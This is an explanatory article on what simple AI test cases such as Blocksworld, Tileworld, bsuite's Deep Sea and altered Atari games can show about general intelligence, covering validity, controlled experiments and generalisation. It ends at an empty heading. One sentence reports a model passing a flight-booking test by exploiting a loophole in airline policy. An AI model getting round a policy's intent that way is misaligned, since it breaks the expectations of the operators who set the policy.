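# Choosing test cases for artificial general intelligence: what simple experiments can and cannot show

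## What a simple test case is and what it is asked to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks its designers did not foresee. Researchers who try to build such a machine, or to measure how close existing systems come to one, often work with small artificial tasks such as stacking blocks, finding a way across a grid, completing a pattern, or playing a simple game. These tasks matter for what researchers infer from the results rather than for their practical use, so the study of test cases is largely about when those inferences hold.

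*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gives one such task in full. Three blocks, a, b and c, are on a table with nothing on top of them, and the hand that moves them is empty. The goal is to have a on b, which takes one action, stacking a on b.

A program that searches through the possible moves would give that answer, as would a one-line script that prints "stack a on b" whatever the problem. A language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) would also give it if the same exercise had appeared in its training text. A machine that put one random block on another would be right one time in six, since three blocks allow six such stackings. The correct answer alone is therefore very weak evidence about the machine that gave it.

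Testing on more and larger problems rules out some explanations for a good score, such as luck or a fixed script. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks, some of which require plans of more than 1,000 steps. What a good score on these problems establishes depends on the claim it is used to support.

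### The basic terms

A test case is a task, or a small family of tasks, that a researcher gives to a system to learn something about the system beyond its performance on those tasks. The three-block problem is an example. Software engineers often use the term more narrowly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses it to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria.

A toy problem is a task deliberately simplified so that few factors affect the outcome and the right answer is known. Corrêa and colleagues explain planning with a toy problem in which a truck has to take a package from Paris to London. The solution is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. The problem leaves out fuel, traffic and the need to cross the English Channel.

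A microworld is a small artificial setting whose objects and rules are all known, and in which one can pose many problems. The standard example is Blocksworld, a table of blocks. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes one simulated version as accessible, deterministic, static and discrete. This means that the program can observe everything relevant, each action has exactly one result, nothing changes while the program chooses an action, and the world changes in separate steps.

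A test bed is an environment in which an experimenter can vary conditions and observe how a system behaves. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a well-known one. A simulated robot moves about a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear around it. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world, for instance to see which way of deliberating suits which kind of environment.

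A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *Computational Test Beds for Synthetic and Robotic Agents* (Shylaja, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes the benchmark, which is the standardized task, from the test bed, which is the environment in which one can run, observe and measure it. The block problems of Corrêa and colleagues belong to a benchmark of 360 planning tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, and a system's score is the number of tasks for which it produces a valid plan. The terms overlap in practice, since a single block problem can be a toy problem, take place in a microworld and count as one item in a benchmark.

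General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks, including unforeseen ones. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues describe general-purpose AI in terms of this breadth. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead emphasizes how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system might do many things and still be slow to learn another.

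### Four claims and what each assumes

Researchers use scores on simple tasks to support four claims. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. One design beats another under stated conditions.
2. A system has a certain ability, such as planning.
3. A system is more general than an earlier one.
4. The field is nearer to general intelligence.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the underlying logic in one line. Let M(F) stand for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for a set of assumptions and I for the inference someone wants to draw. Then

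M(F) ∧ A → I.

The inference depends on the assumptions as well as the scores. Supporting a stronger claim with the same scores requires adding assumptions.

A simple test case has to meet the fewest conditions when it is used to compare designs. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, solved 34 of the 45 block problems, while Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 29. The narrow claim that Gemini solved more of these problems in this experiment requires only that both systems were given the same problems and that their answers were marked correctly.

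A claim about further problems of the same kind needs more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together suffice: the test items are independent of the systems, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The number of items limits what can be claimed here. In the pattern most favourable to the model, it solved every problem the planner solved and five more. If the two systems were equally good, each of those five disagreements would be equally likely to favour either system, and all five would favour the same one with a probability of one in sixteen (2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625). Even this pattern would therefore only suggest that the model is better. Such calculations are rare in the literature. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates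 or statistical tests to compare results.

The stated conditions also matter because they can change the result. The planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task, whereas the language models ran on large clusters of graphics chips. For language models, the conditions include the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an "agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses a November 2026 benchmark of 391 tasks in simulated physical settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the tests when it could read the simulator's full state and start over without limit, and 30% under the standard rules. If two different models had produced these scores, one with the extra access and one without, a reader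 could easily have mistaken the difference in access for a difference between the models.

Concluding that a system can plan because it solved 34 block problems also assumes that solving these problems takes planning. This assumption concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with some evidence of construct validity.

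A good score can have more than one explanation. The system may have seen the test items, or close variants of them, before the test, which is called contamination. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems to reduce that risk. A model may also rely on familiar words. Debnath and colleagues checked this by renaming the terms of block problems in steps, while leaving the possible moves and the solutions unchanged. The language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% with every term renamed. The model never refused a problem, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that broke the rules. A conventional planner uses only the structure of the problem, so the names don't affect it.

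When Corrêa and colleagues ran the same kind of control with random strings for names, OpenAI's GPT-5 dropped from 21 solved block problems to 12, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 34 to 31. The assumption that the score reflects more than familiar vocabulary is therefore much safer for Gemini. It is still not entirely safe, because the model's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised Blocksworld behind the random strings. It also often used a well-known recipe: take every stack apart, put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. This always works when any valid plan is accepted. Producing a plan of several hundred steps this way takes great accuracy but hardly any search. Whether that counts as planning depends on the definition, which a tester has to settle before the test.

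OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 3 of the 45 block problems, and GPT-5 solved 21. Reading this as a gain in generality requires assuming that block problems represent a wide range of other tasks that nobody ran. Scorpion Maidu's result casts doubt on that assumption, because it solved 29, more than GPT-5, but can only plan from formal descriptions. Block problems are a poor guide even to other planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than Scorpion Maidu, but in Rovers, another of the benchmark's eight domains, it solved 16 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31. The full benchmark, on which GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, is better evidence, but it contains only planning tasks in one formal notation.

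Simple test cases can also lack ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in an experiment matches behaviour in ordinary conditions. Cohen (1995) brought this notion from psychology to experiments on AI programs in *Ecological Validity*. Someone planning a house move, for example, has to work out the objects, rules and goals that a block problem supplies in full. Simple tests can also miss learning. Bieger and colleagues object that most tests measure performance at a single point in time, although a system can only meet unforeseen tasks by adapting, which shows up only over time.

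The claim that the field is nearer to general intelligence depends on all this and on two further assumptions. In the results of Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, within about three years. The improvement is large and real, but to treat it as progress towards general intelligence, one has to assume that the methods behind it will also close the remaining gaps, and that developers did not gain the points by fitting their systems to this type of problem. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2011) warns of a standing danger that researchers will build solutions that excel on the benchmark, whether or not it represents the applications they care about.

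One also cannot simply combine the steps. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) considers cases in which one body of evidence links test scores to reasoning and another links reasoning to some outcome outside the test, and examines what would justify joining the two. Even if each link is sound, the combined inference can fail if "reasoning" meant block problems in one study and legal analysis in the other.

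### Why researchers use simple tasks at all

Researchers use block problems despite the many assumptions they must defend, largely for practical reasons. A program can mark a block plan by simulating its steps and checking where the blocks end up, and this stays easy when finding a plan is hard. Debnath and colleagues searched exhaustively for the shortest solutions to 200 block problems, with a cap of 12 steps and a fixed budget, and found them for only 126. Anthropic describes marking by program as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and marking by human experts as expensive and slow.

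Known right answers are harder to find in realistic tasks. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. In Blocksworld the rules are complete, so whether block a is on block b is not open to interpretation.

Tasks that take few resources to run are also easy to repeat. Language models give different answers on different runs, and a model that succeeds three times in four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so one run is a poor basis for any claim. It also matters that other people can repeat the test. McCarthy (1984), in *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, complained that papers often described a program's results on a single sample problem, so readers could suspect that the author had tuned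 the program to that problem. McCarthy wanted authors to state how general their programs were, and thought students would enjoy looking for a simple example that a program was supposed to solve but didn't. Public benchmarks now serve part of this purpose because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, they let others reproduce a score, which nobody can do with an impression from a few casual questions.

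The remaining reason is that no complete test of general intelligence exists. A list of tasks cannot include unforeseen ones, and the best-known attempt to cover every environment, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence formula, cannot be computed exactly. Bieger and colleagues call the search for a single test, or even a standard battery, futile. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) agrees that small tests can at best indicate a direction, but argues that synthetic tasks based on researchers' intuitions about intelligence have a poor record and that evaluation should turn to work people actually do. One proposal is to train a system only on text from before the Bitcoin white paper and see whether it can produce equivalent research.

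A test like that would have far more ecological validity than a table of blocks, but its results would be much harder to interpret. If the system failed, we could not tell from the failure alone whether it lacked cryptography, economics, persistence or a sense of which problems are worth solving. Debnath and colleagues could say what caused the drop in performance on their block problems because they had changed only the names of the terms.

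## Controlled experiments in small artificial worlds

Simplifying a task lets researchers change one factor, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in the results to that factor. This is often impossible outside a simulation. If a delivery robot does worse in a new building, the cause may be the floor, the lighting or the crowds, and researchers cannot recreate the old crowds there to find out. In a simulated building, they can change the floor while keeping the lighting and crowds the same.

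A design d has an average score Y(d, e) in an environment e. The difference Y(d₁, e) − Y(d₂, e) is how much better d₁ scores than d₂ in e. An experimenter who can also change the environment can compare this difference in e₁ and e₂ to find out whether the better design depends on the environment.

### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld in 1990 to make this kind of comparison. They wanted to know how an agent should ration its thinking when the world keeps changing while it thinks. An agent that thinks for too long acts on outdated information, and one that thinks too little picks poor goals. They hypothesized that the right way to ration thinking depends largely on the environment.

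The robot moves one cell at a time and has to push its tiles around obstacles. A hole takes one or more tiles, and the robot earns points for it only once the hole is full. A hole may vanish before the robot gets there. The experimenter sets how quickly objects appear and disappear and how much the holes differ in value and difficulty. The experimenter also sets how fast the robot thinks relative to how fast it acts, how it chooses between holes, and how readily it reconsiders its plan.

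The robot's design comes from earlier work by Pollack, the philosopher Michael Bratman and others, in which having a plan saves an agent from weighing every new option. Once the robot has committed to a hole, a quick filter discards any new hole unless it is worth more than the current one by a set margin. Holes that pass the filter go on to deliberation, a slower step in which the robot compares its options.

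The robot can deliberate in two ways. The simple way is to pick the hole with the highest score. The other uses an estimate of "likely value":

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ))

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum covers as many of the nearest tiles t₁, t₂, … as the hole needs. The factor of 2 accounts for the agent's trip from the hole to each tile and back. LV is therefore roughly the number of points per step.

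Suppose one hole is worth 60 points, is 5 steps away and needs two tiles, which are 2 and 3 steps from it. Its LV is 60 / (5 + 4 + 6) = 4. Another hole is worth 40 points, is 2 steps away and needs one tile, 1 step from it. Its LV is 40 / (2 + 2) = 10. A robot that chooses by score heads for the first hole, while one that chooses by LV heads for the second, which it can fill in about 4 steps instead of 15. The formula is still crude because it leaves out obstacles, the chance that the hole will vanish, and the steps needed to get behind a tile before pushing it.

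The filter can let through poor options and reject good ones. Suppose the robot is on its way to the 40-point hole, and the filter lets through only holes worth at least 20 points more. The 60-point hole passes, and the robot takes time to calculate that its LV is only 4. Now a 45-point hole opens one step from the robot, with a tile one step from the hole. Its LV is 45 / (1 + 2) = 15, the highest of the three, but the filter rejects it before the robot can calculate this. Such a filter helps only if the thinking time it saves is worth more than the opportunities it rejects, which depends on how slow the thinking is and how fast the world changes.

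Pollack and Ringuette varied the filter and the relative speed of thinking and acting, and compared the points the robot collected. These initial experiments did not show a clear benefit from filtering. That makes sense if comparing a few holes takes little time, because a filter then can't save much time. In an adjustable world, an experimenter can follow up by making deliberation slower and repeating the comparison. The results may not hold outside the grid, however. The AI researcher Steve Hanks objected that the robot's way of planning was feasible only because the world was so simple.

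### The same question for language models

Language models that write out their reasoning before they act have made Tileworld's question relevant again, because most tests of these models pause the environment while the model reasons. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built versions of three games (Freeway, Snake and Overcooked) that keep running. The game advances after the model has produced a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default one, such as continuing in the same direction. Counting tokens instead of seconds prevents hardware speed from affecting the results.

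The experimenters varied the difficulty of the game and the time pressure separately, and ran each agent 32 times in every setting. One agent planned at length and then carried out its plan. With the difficulty fixed at medium, its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time allowed per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In Snake, for example, it steered into a wall because it was following a plan for a position that the snake had already left. The other agent reacted at every step and did little reasoning. Time pressure hardly affected it, but with the time pressure fixed, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. A combined agent, AgileThinker, ran a slow planning process and a fast reactive one in parallel, and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell to 0.58 under the highest time pressure and to 0.50 in the hardest games.

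The comparison between the two agents is not fully controlled, because they differ in model as well as design. The reactive agent ran on DeepSeek V3 and the planning agent on DeepSeek R1. The drop in each agent's own score is easier to interpret, since only the game changed. Wen and colleagues also tried R1 as a reactive agent by cutting off its reasoning at the limit. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, mostly because its reasoning was cut off before it had chosen a move.

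In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues went on to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on Frogger and Snake under time pressure. To find out which part of their method mattered, they began with a model trained on games that wait for the player and added one component at a time. The table gives the share of the possible reward that each version earned in Snake, on tasks of the kind used in training.

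| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the player | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| + game keeps moving during training | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| + model sees new positions while it reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| + time pressure rises gradually in training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Showing the model new positions while it reasons adds 0.38 at 200 tokens per step and almost nothing at 100. Raising the time pressure gradually adds nothing at 200 tokens and 0.33 at 100. Testing at only one speed would have made one of these components look useless. Pollack and Ringuette had expected this kind of dependence on the environment.

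The table covers only four of the eight possible combinations of the three components. It therefore doesn't show whether the gradual schedule would help as much without the updated positions, and the gain in each row measures only what that component adds to the ones above it. The gain from the gradual schedule was also smaller on a Snake task that was not used in training, where the reward at 50 tokens rose from 0.57 to 0.60, compared with a rise from 0.60 to 0.85 on the familiar tasks.

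AgileThinker, the best design in the 2025 experiments, did badly in these. On the unfamiliar tasks it earned 18% of the reward on average, compared with 83% for the new method. The two results are compatible because Schneider and colleagues gave it a much smaller model and between 50 and 400 tokens per step, whereas Wen and colleagues had allowed thousands. A claim that AgileThinker copes well with time pressure therefore has to specify the range of pressures it covers.

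### Deep Sea

In the games above, difficulty is a matter of degree. For some tasks, we can calculate in advance how a system without a certain ability will do, which makes the result easier to interpret. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), collects tasks of this type for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each experiment is meant to target one issue, leave out confounding factors, be challenging, come in a range of sizes, and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

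One of the tasks, Deep Sea, tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. An agent that goes right at every step gets a reward of 1, minus a total penalty of 0.01. Any other route yields zero or slightly less. The small penalties therefore teach an agent to stay left, away from the only positive reward. The agent also can't succeed by repeating the same action, because which of its two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell.

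An agent that moves at random goes right N times in a row with probability 2⁻ᴺ. That is about 1 in 1,000 for N = 10, 1 in a million for N = 20, and 1 in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Over the experiment's 10,000 episodes, a random agent would reach the reward about ten times on the smallest grid (N = 10) and would have about a 1% chance of reaching it even once on a grid with N = 20.

An agent could therefore succeed on the small grid by blind luck, and how learning time grows with N is much more informative. Going from N = 10 to N = 20 multiplies the random agent's expected wait by 1,024. If a method's learning time grew with the cube of N, the same increase would multiply it by eight. Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms on sizes from 10 to 50. Bootstrapped DQN scaled to larger grids, but DQN and A2C, which explore mainly by adding randomness to their choices, did not. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several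 different estimates of what each action is worth and acts on one of them for a whole episode, so it can follow an untested plan to the bottom of the grid instead of changing course at every step.

Another task in the collection tests memory. The agent sees a single signal at the start, either +1 or −1, and has to repeat it N steps later. A2C, whose network had a memory, did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance beyond that, because its training procedure passed information about errors back through only 30 steps. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN had no working memory and failed at every length above 1. Yet Bootstrapped DQN had done best on Deep Sea, so either result alone would be little evidence of which system is more general.

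Osband and colleagues compare such tasks to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. Suppose a team tries to improve how its agent explores, but the agent does no better at a large, expensive game. Either the change didn't improve exploration, or poor exploration wasn't what limited the agent's performance. Running the agent on the small tasks can help show which is true, and in 2019 a complete run with DQN cost less than six dollars.

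*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) uses Deep Sea to compare three approaches to exploration. Thompson sampling and K-learning, which account for the agent's uncertainty about its estimates, scaled to large grids. Soft Q-learning, which spreads its choices over promising actions without accounting for that uncertainty, did not scale. The pattern was the same with small neural networks and plain tables of values, so the networks did not cause the difference.

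These findings hold for a grid in which the same action always has the same effect. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) adds randomness to Deep Sea. With this change, Bootstrapped DQN lost much of its performance, and only the paper's new method, TDU, came close to the best possible result on both versions. Results on the original grid were therefore not enough to conclude that Bootstrapped DQN explores well in general, and changing one property of the grid was enough to show this.

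### Intervening on Atari games

Deep Sea tests how an algorithm learns. Controlled experiments are just as useful for finding out what an agent has learned after training. In the 2010s many researchers trained agents on old Atari games, and when an agent did well they tended to describe its behaviour in human terms. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The quickest way to score is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. Some agents sent the ball through such a tunnel, and their developers speculated that the agents had learned to dig one on purpose.

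The usual software for these experiments ran the original games, whose inner workings are hard to read or change. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore wrote their own versions, which an experimenter can pause, rearrange and resume. They trained two agents on Breakout, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million, and ran each 30 times in every altered situation.

To test the hypothesis that the agents understood tunnels, Foley and colleagues gave them walls with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and repeated this for every brick in the wall. An agent that understood tunnels should finish one quickly wherever the tunnel was. The agents instead sent the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like. One favoured the right side of the screen, and the other the centre column. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis for these two agents.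 Watching ordinary games could not have ruled it out, because an agent that always aims at the centre column will also dig a tunnel there.

The agents did better on a test in which the ball started at unusual angles. They could usually return it, and the agent with more training cleared the whole level at least once from every angle except horizontal, from which the ball can never reach a brick.

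Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to more than 30 games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in the memory of the original game while it runs. Their clearest example is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent could therefore play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball, and its score would look the same either way. HackAtari tests for this by freezing the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that watched the ball would play just as well, but the trained agents got worse.

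Most of the changes in HackAtari make the games easier. If they made the games harder, an agent might do worse simply because of the added difficulty. To check that their changes did simplify the games, Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people play 15 of them, first in the original version and then in the altered one. The players' scores rose in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

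Two features of the design weaken the comparison with people. The human players all played the altered game last, so some of their improvement may come from practice, while the agents had stopped learning. The experimenters also picked these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. The results therefore show that trained agents can fail at easier versions of a game they have mastered, but not how often this happens. On a broader set of about 30 changes, every algorithm still did worse, although IMPALA's average stayed above that of human experts. All these agents had learned a single game from its screen, which is too narrow a test to support the title's claim about human intelligence.

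### What an experiment is for

An experiment can be well controlled and still not be worth running. Cohen (1995), in *The Purposes of Experiments*, illustrates this with two imaginary researchers. One compares two learning algorithms to see which is faster, but has no good answer when a colleague asks how anyone will use the result. The other compares identical twins raised together with identical twins raised apart. This comparison is worth making because it helps separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing in people generally, not just in the twins studied.

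Cohen calls experiments like the first, which have no research question behind them, "face value experiments". Their results are unlikely to bear on a larger question, because an experimenter has to decide what to hold constant with that question in mind. By this standard, the Breakout test with unfinished tunnels is a good experiment, even though its scores are of no interest in themselves. A table ranking ten agents by their Breakout scores would be a face value experiment unless someone could name the question the ranking was meant to answer.

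The question also determines how hard the task should be. Cohen (1995), in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, warns of floor and ceiling effects, which occur when a task is so hard or so easy that both systems being compared get about the same score. Because these effects are hard to predict, Cohen recommends a small pilot experiment to detect them. An adjustable world makes them easy to correct. In the real-time games of November 2026, the new training method and its closest rival performed about equally at 400 tokens per step and differed only at smaller allowances.

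Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, makes a similar complaint about recent work on Atari games. Researchers have concentrated on beating earlier scores. Castro thinks the games are still useful for finding out why algorithms behave as they do, although many researchers now dismiss them because higher scores are difficult to get. The rankings were never very reliable. The developers of an algorithm called SimPLe reported that it beat an older one, Rainbow, when both had little training data, but other researchers then showed that Rainbow was significantly stronger with proper tuning. Some popular software packages also end a training episode when the player loses one life, while others end it only when the game is over. Castro found that this setting alone can change the results considerably, so two laboratories that report scores on the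 same game may have run different experiments.

Castro prefers games that professional designers made for human players, because researchers who build an environment for their own field may build in their own expectations. That concern could apply to Deep Sea, since Ian Osband is first author on both the bsuite paper and the paper that introduced Bootstrapped DQN, the only one of the three algorithms that scaled. The calculation that a random agent needs about 2ᴺ attempts is correct whoever designed the grid, but the possible bias is a reason to question how often other problems resemble Deep Sea. Games made for people avoid this bias, but they contain unplanned features, such as the opponent in Pong whose paddle reveals the ball's position.

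## Whether results in a small world hold in a larger one

An experiment in a small world shows which design is better there. Researchers usually want to know more than that, and the step to a larger world needs an argument of its own. AI Magazine's *Vol. 14 No. 4* (1993) carried an article on test beds by Steve Hanks, Paul Cohen and Martha Pollack, one of the two designers of Tileworld. In it, Hanks called this step the extensibility argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

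1. Researchers can study some feature of the world, such as how fast it changes, on its own.
2. The principle they find does not depend on the simplifications they made to isolate that feature.
3. The principle will therefore still hold when they remove the simplifications.

Suppose an environment consists of the feature under study, f, and everything the experimenter simplified, s. Let D(f, s) be how much better design d₁ scores than design d₂ in that environment.

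An experimenter in a small world varies f and keeps s at its simple value, s₀, but draws a conclusion about D(f, s₁), where s₁ is the more complicated world. The second premise is, in effect, that D has the same sign at s₀ and s₁, and no experiment run entirely at s₀ can confirm this. The support has to come from an explanation of why d₁ does better, or from experiments that also vary s.

### The blocks world

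Some findings from the blocks world clearly extend to larger ones. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* names one block problem, Sussman's anomaly, as the leading planning benchmark for many years. Block c is on block a, and b is on the table beside them. The goals are to have a on b and b on c, and a program has to plan for both together to avoid undoing its own work. If it takes the goals one at a time, it can move c away and put a on b, but then it has to take a off again to move b. If it starts by putting b on c, it has to undo that to get at a.

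This difficulty does not depend on there being only three blocks, so it carries over to any larger world where the same situation can arise. A program that cannot order these moves on an otherwise empty table will also fail when the same arrangement occurs among crates in a warehouse.

A method that solves a problem in a small world may not work in a larger one. Counting only which block is on which, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, so a program can check them all, but ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill blamed this kind of growth, the "combinatorial explosion", for much of the disappointment in AI research until then.

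SHRDLU, the best-known program for a world of blocks, was about language. Winograd (1971) presented it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. The program controlled a simulated robot with a hand and an eye. A person typed ordinary English, and the program moved blocks, answered questions about the scene and explained its actions when asked questions such as "Why did you clear off that block?" Its vocabulary was about 200 words.

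Earlier programs had mostly matched fixed patterns of words. SHRDLU combined grammar, word meanings and reasoning about the blocks, and each part could call on the others while processing a sentence. Given the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", it first read "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. It then searched the scene for such a pyramid and, if it found none, tried another reading.

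In his thesis, Winograd claimed that SHRDLU's language programs did not depend on any particular subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses. He reported that the grammar and the programs for meaning took up 22,500 words of computer memory, and the dictionary and the facts about blocks took up 16,500. Making SHRDLU talk about another subject would have meant rewriting most of the dictionary and facts, and most subjects would need more of both than a table of toy blocks does.

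Checking a phrase against the scene also relied on the simplifications. It worked because the program had a complete list of the objects on the table. People often mention things their listener has never seen, and the listener then can't learn anything about the sentence's grammar from failing to find the object.

Three years later, Winograd (1974) acknowledged the limits in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. One example is the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has asked for the toolbox, "it" is the table, because tools can't mend a broken bottle. If the speaker has asked for furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, because polish can't mend a broken table but may help if the spilt drink has damaged the surface. The listener has to know about bottles, tools and polish, and work out why the speaker is telling the story.

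SHRDLU had a very small part of this ability. If someone asked whether there was a green block on a table and then "What color is it?", the program took "it" to mean the table, since the person evidently knew the block's colour. Winograd wrote that such rules touched "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge". The second premise thus held for much of SHRDLU's grammar, which covered many kinds of English sentence on any subject, but failed for the part of the program that worked out what speakers meant.

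### Joining small worlds together

Researchers at MIT hoped to get from microworlds to everyday life by making the microworlds gradually more realistic and then combining them. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus argue that this could not work. They distinguish a universe, a set of related facts, from a world, an organized body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. Business and the theatre are worlds in this sense, and each can be understood only by someone who already shares ordinary human concerns.

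Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that microworlds are "isolated meaningless domains" that researchers cannot combine into the everyday world. Suppose researchers tried to model business by combining a microworld of prices, another of contracts and a third of offices. To follow a negotiation, a program would also need to know why people want money, what an insult is and when a silence means no. Researchers could not put this knowledge in a separate fourth microworld, because the first three already depend on it.

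This is an objection to the first premise, at least for language and common sense. If a feature gets its meaning from everything around it, studying it in isolation changes it. The objection has less force for features that do not depend on human purposes. For example, the number of possible block arrangements grows combinatorially whether or not the blocks matter to anyone.

Later history supports part of the argument. Language models now easily handle sentences like the one about the Coke bottle, but they learned to do this from enormous amounts of text, not from microworlds joined together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had directed their criticism at programs built from explicit symbols and rules, and they saw neural networks, which learn from examples, as a possible alternative.

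Their history of neural networks includes a small result that people extended too far. An early network, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. The weights then have to satisfy

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ.

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, since θ is not negative. This contradicts the third condition, so no choice of weights works. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published much more general results of this kind about single-layer perceptrons. They also gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile, and many researchers treated the question as settled.

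With a second layer, however, the problem above is easy. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output switches on when the first unit is active and the second is not. The theorem extends to larger problems, since a one-layer perceptron does no better when it has more inputs to compare, but it does not extend to networks with more layers. The simplification that mattered was in the system, so extensibility arguments have to cover simplifications of the system as well as of the environment.

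### What the simplification removes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to an earlier step, in which the researcher turns a real situation into a microworld. A planning program receives the fact that block a is on block b. A camera pointed at a table delivers only brightness values, and a system must work out from them that there are separate objects, where each one ends and which of them matter. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that this abstraction is the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers were doing it themselves and then crediting the program with solving the problem. He proposed building complete robots, very simple at first, that cope with ordinary surroundings from the start.

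The objection is strong when the conclusion is about acting in the physical world. Even if a program solves every block problem it is given, its success is no evidence about whether it could find the blocks. The objection matters less for a comparison of two planners that will receive the same facts from the same vision system, provided those facts are reliable.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, and experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise. A program that deletes the wrong file has made a real mistake in an environment that nobody simplified for the experiment. But Brooks's point about perception still applies, because a computer's files already have names and boundaries.

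Simplifying a task can also make it misleadingly hard. *Collected Notes from the Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991) includes a position paper by David Chapman, who had helped build Pengi, a program that played a video game. Chapman argued that toy domains are "too hard because they are too simple". Real environments are full of regularities that an agent can use. Simplification removes them, often leaving only a search problem that becomes unmanageable as it grows.

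Chapman's main example is artificial noise. Researchers commonly added random events to a simulation to imitate the unpredictability of real life, but much of what happens in real life only looks random to an agent that does not know the causes. Suppose an office corridor fills with people at noon every day. A delivery robot that notices this can go at eleven. If a simulator blocks the corridor equally often but at random times, a robot that looks for patterns has nothing to find. An experimenter who compared it with a robot that only reacts would see no difference, and might wrongly conclude that looking for patterns does not help in a real office.

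### The debate over Tileworld

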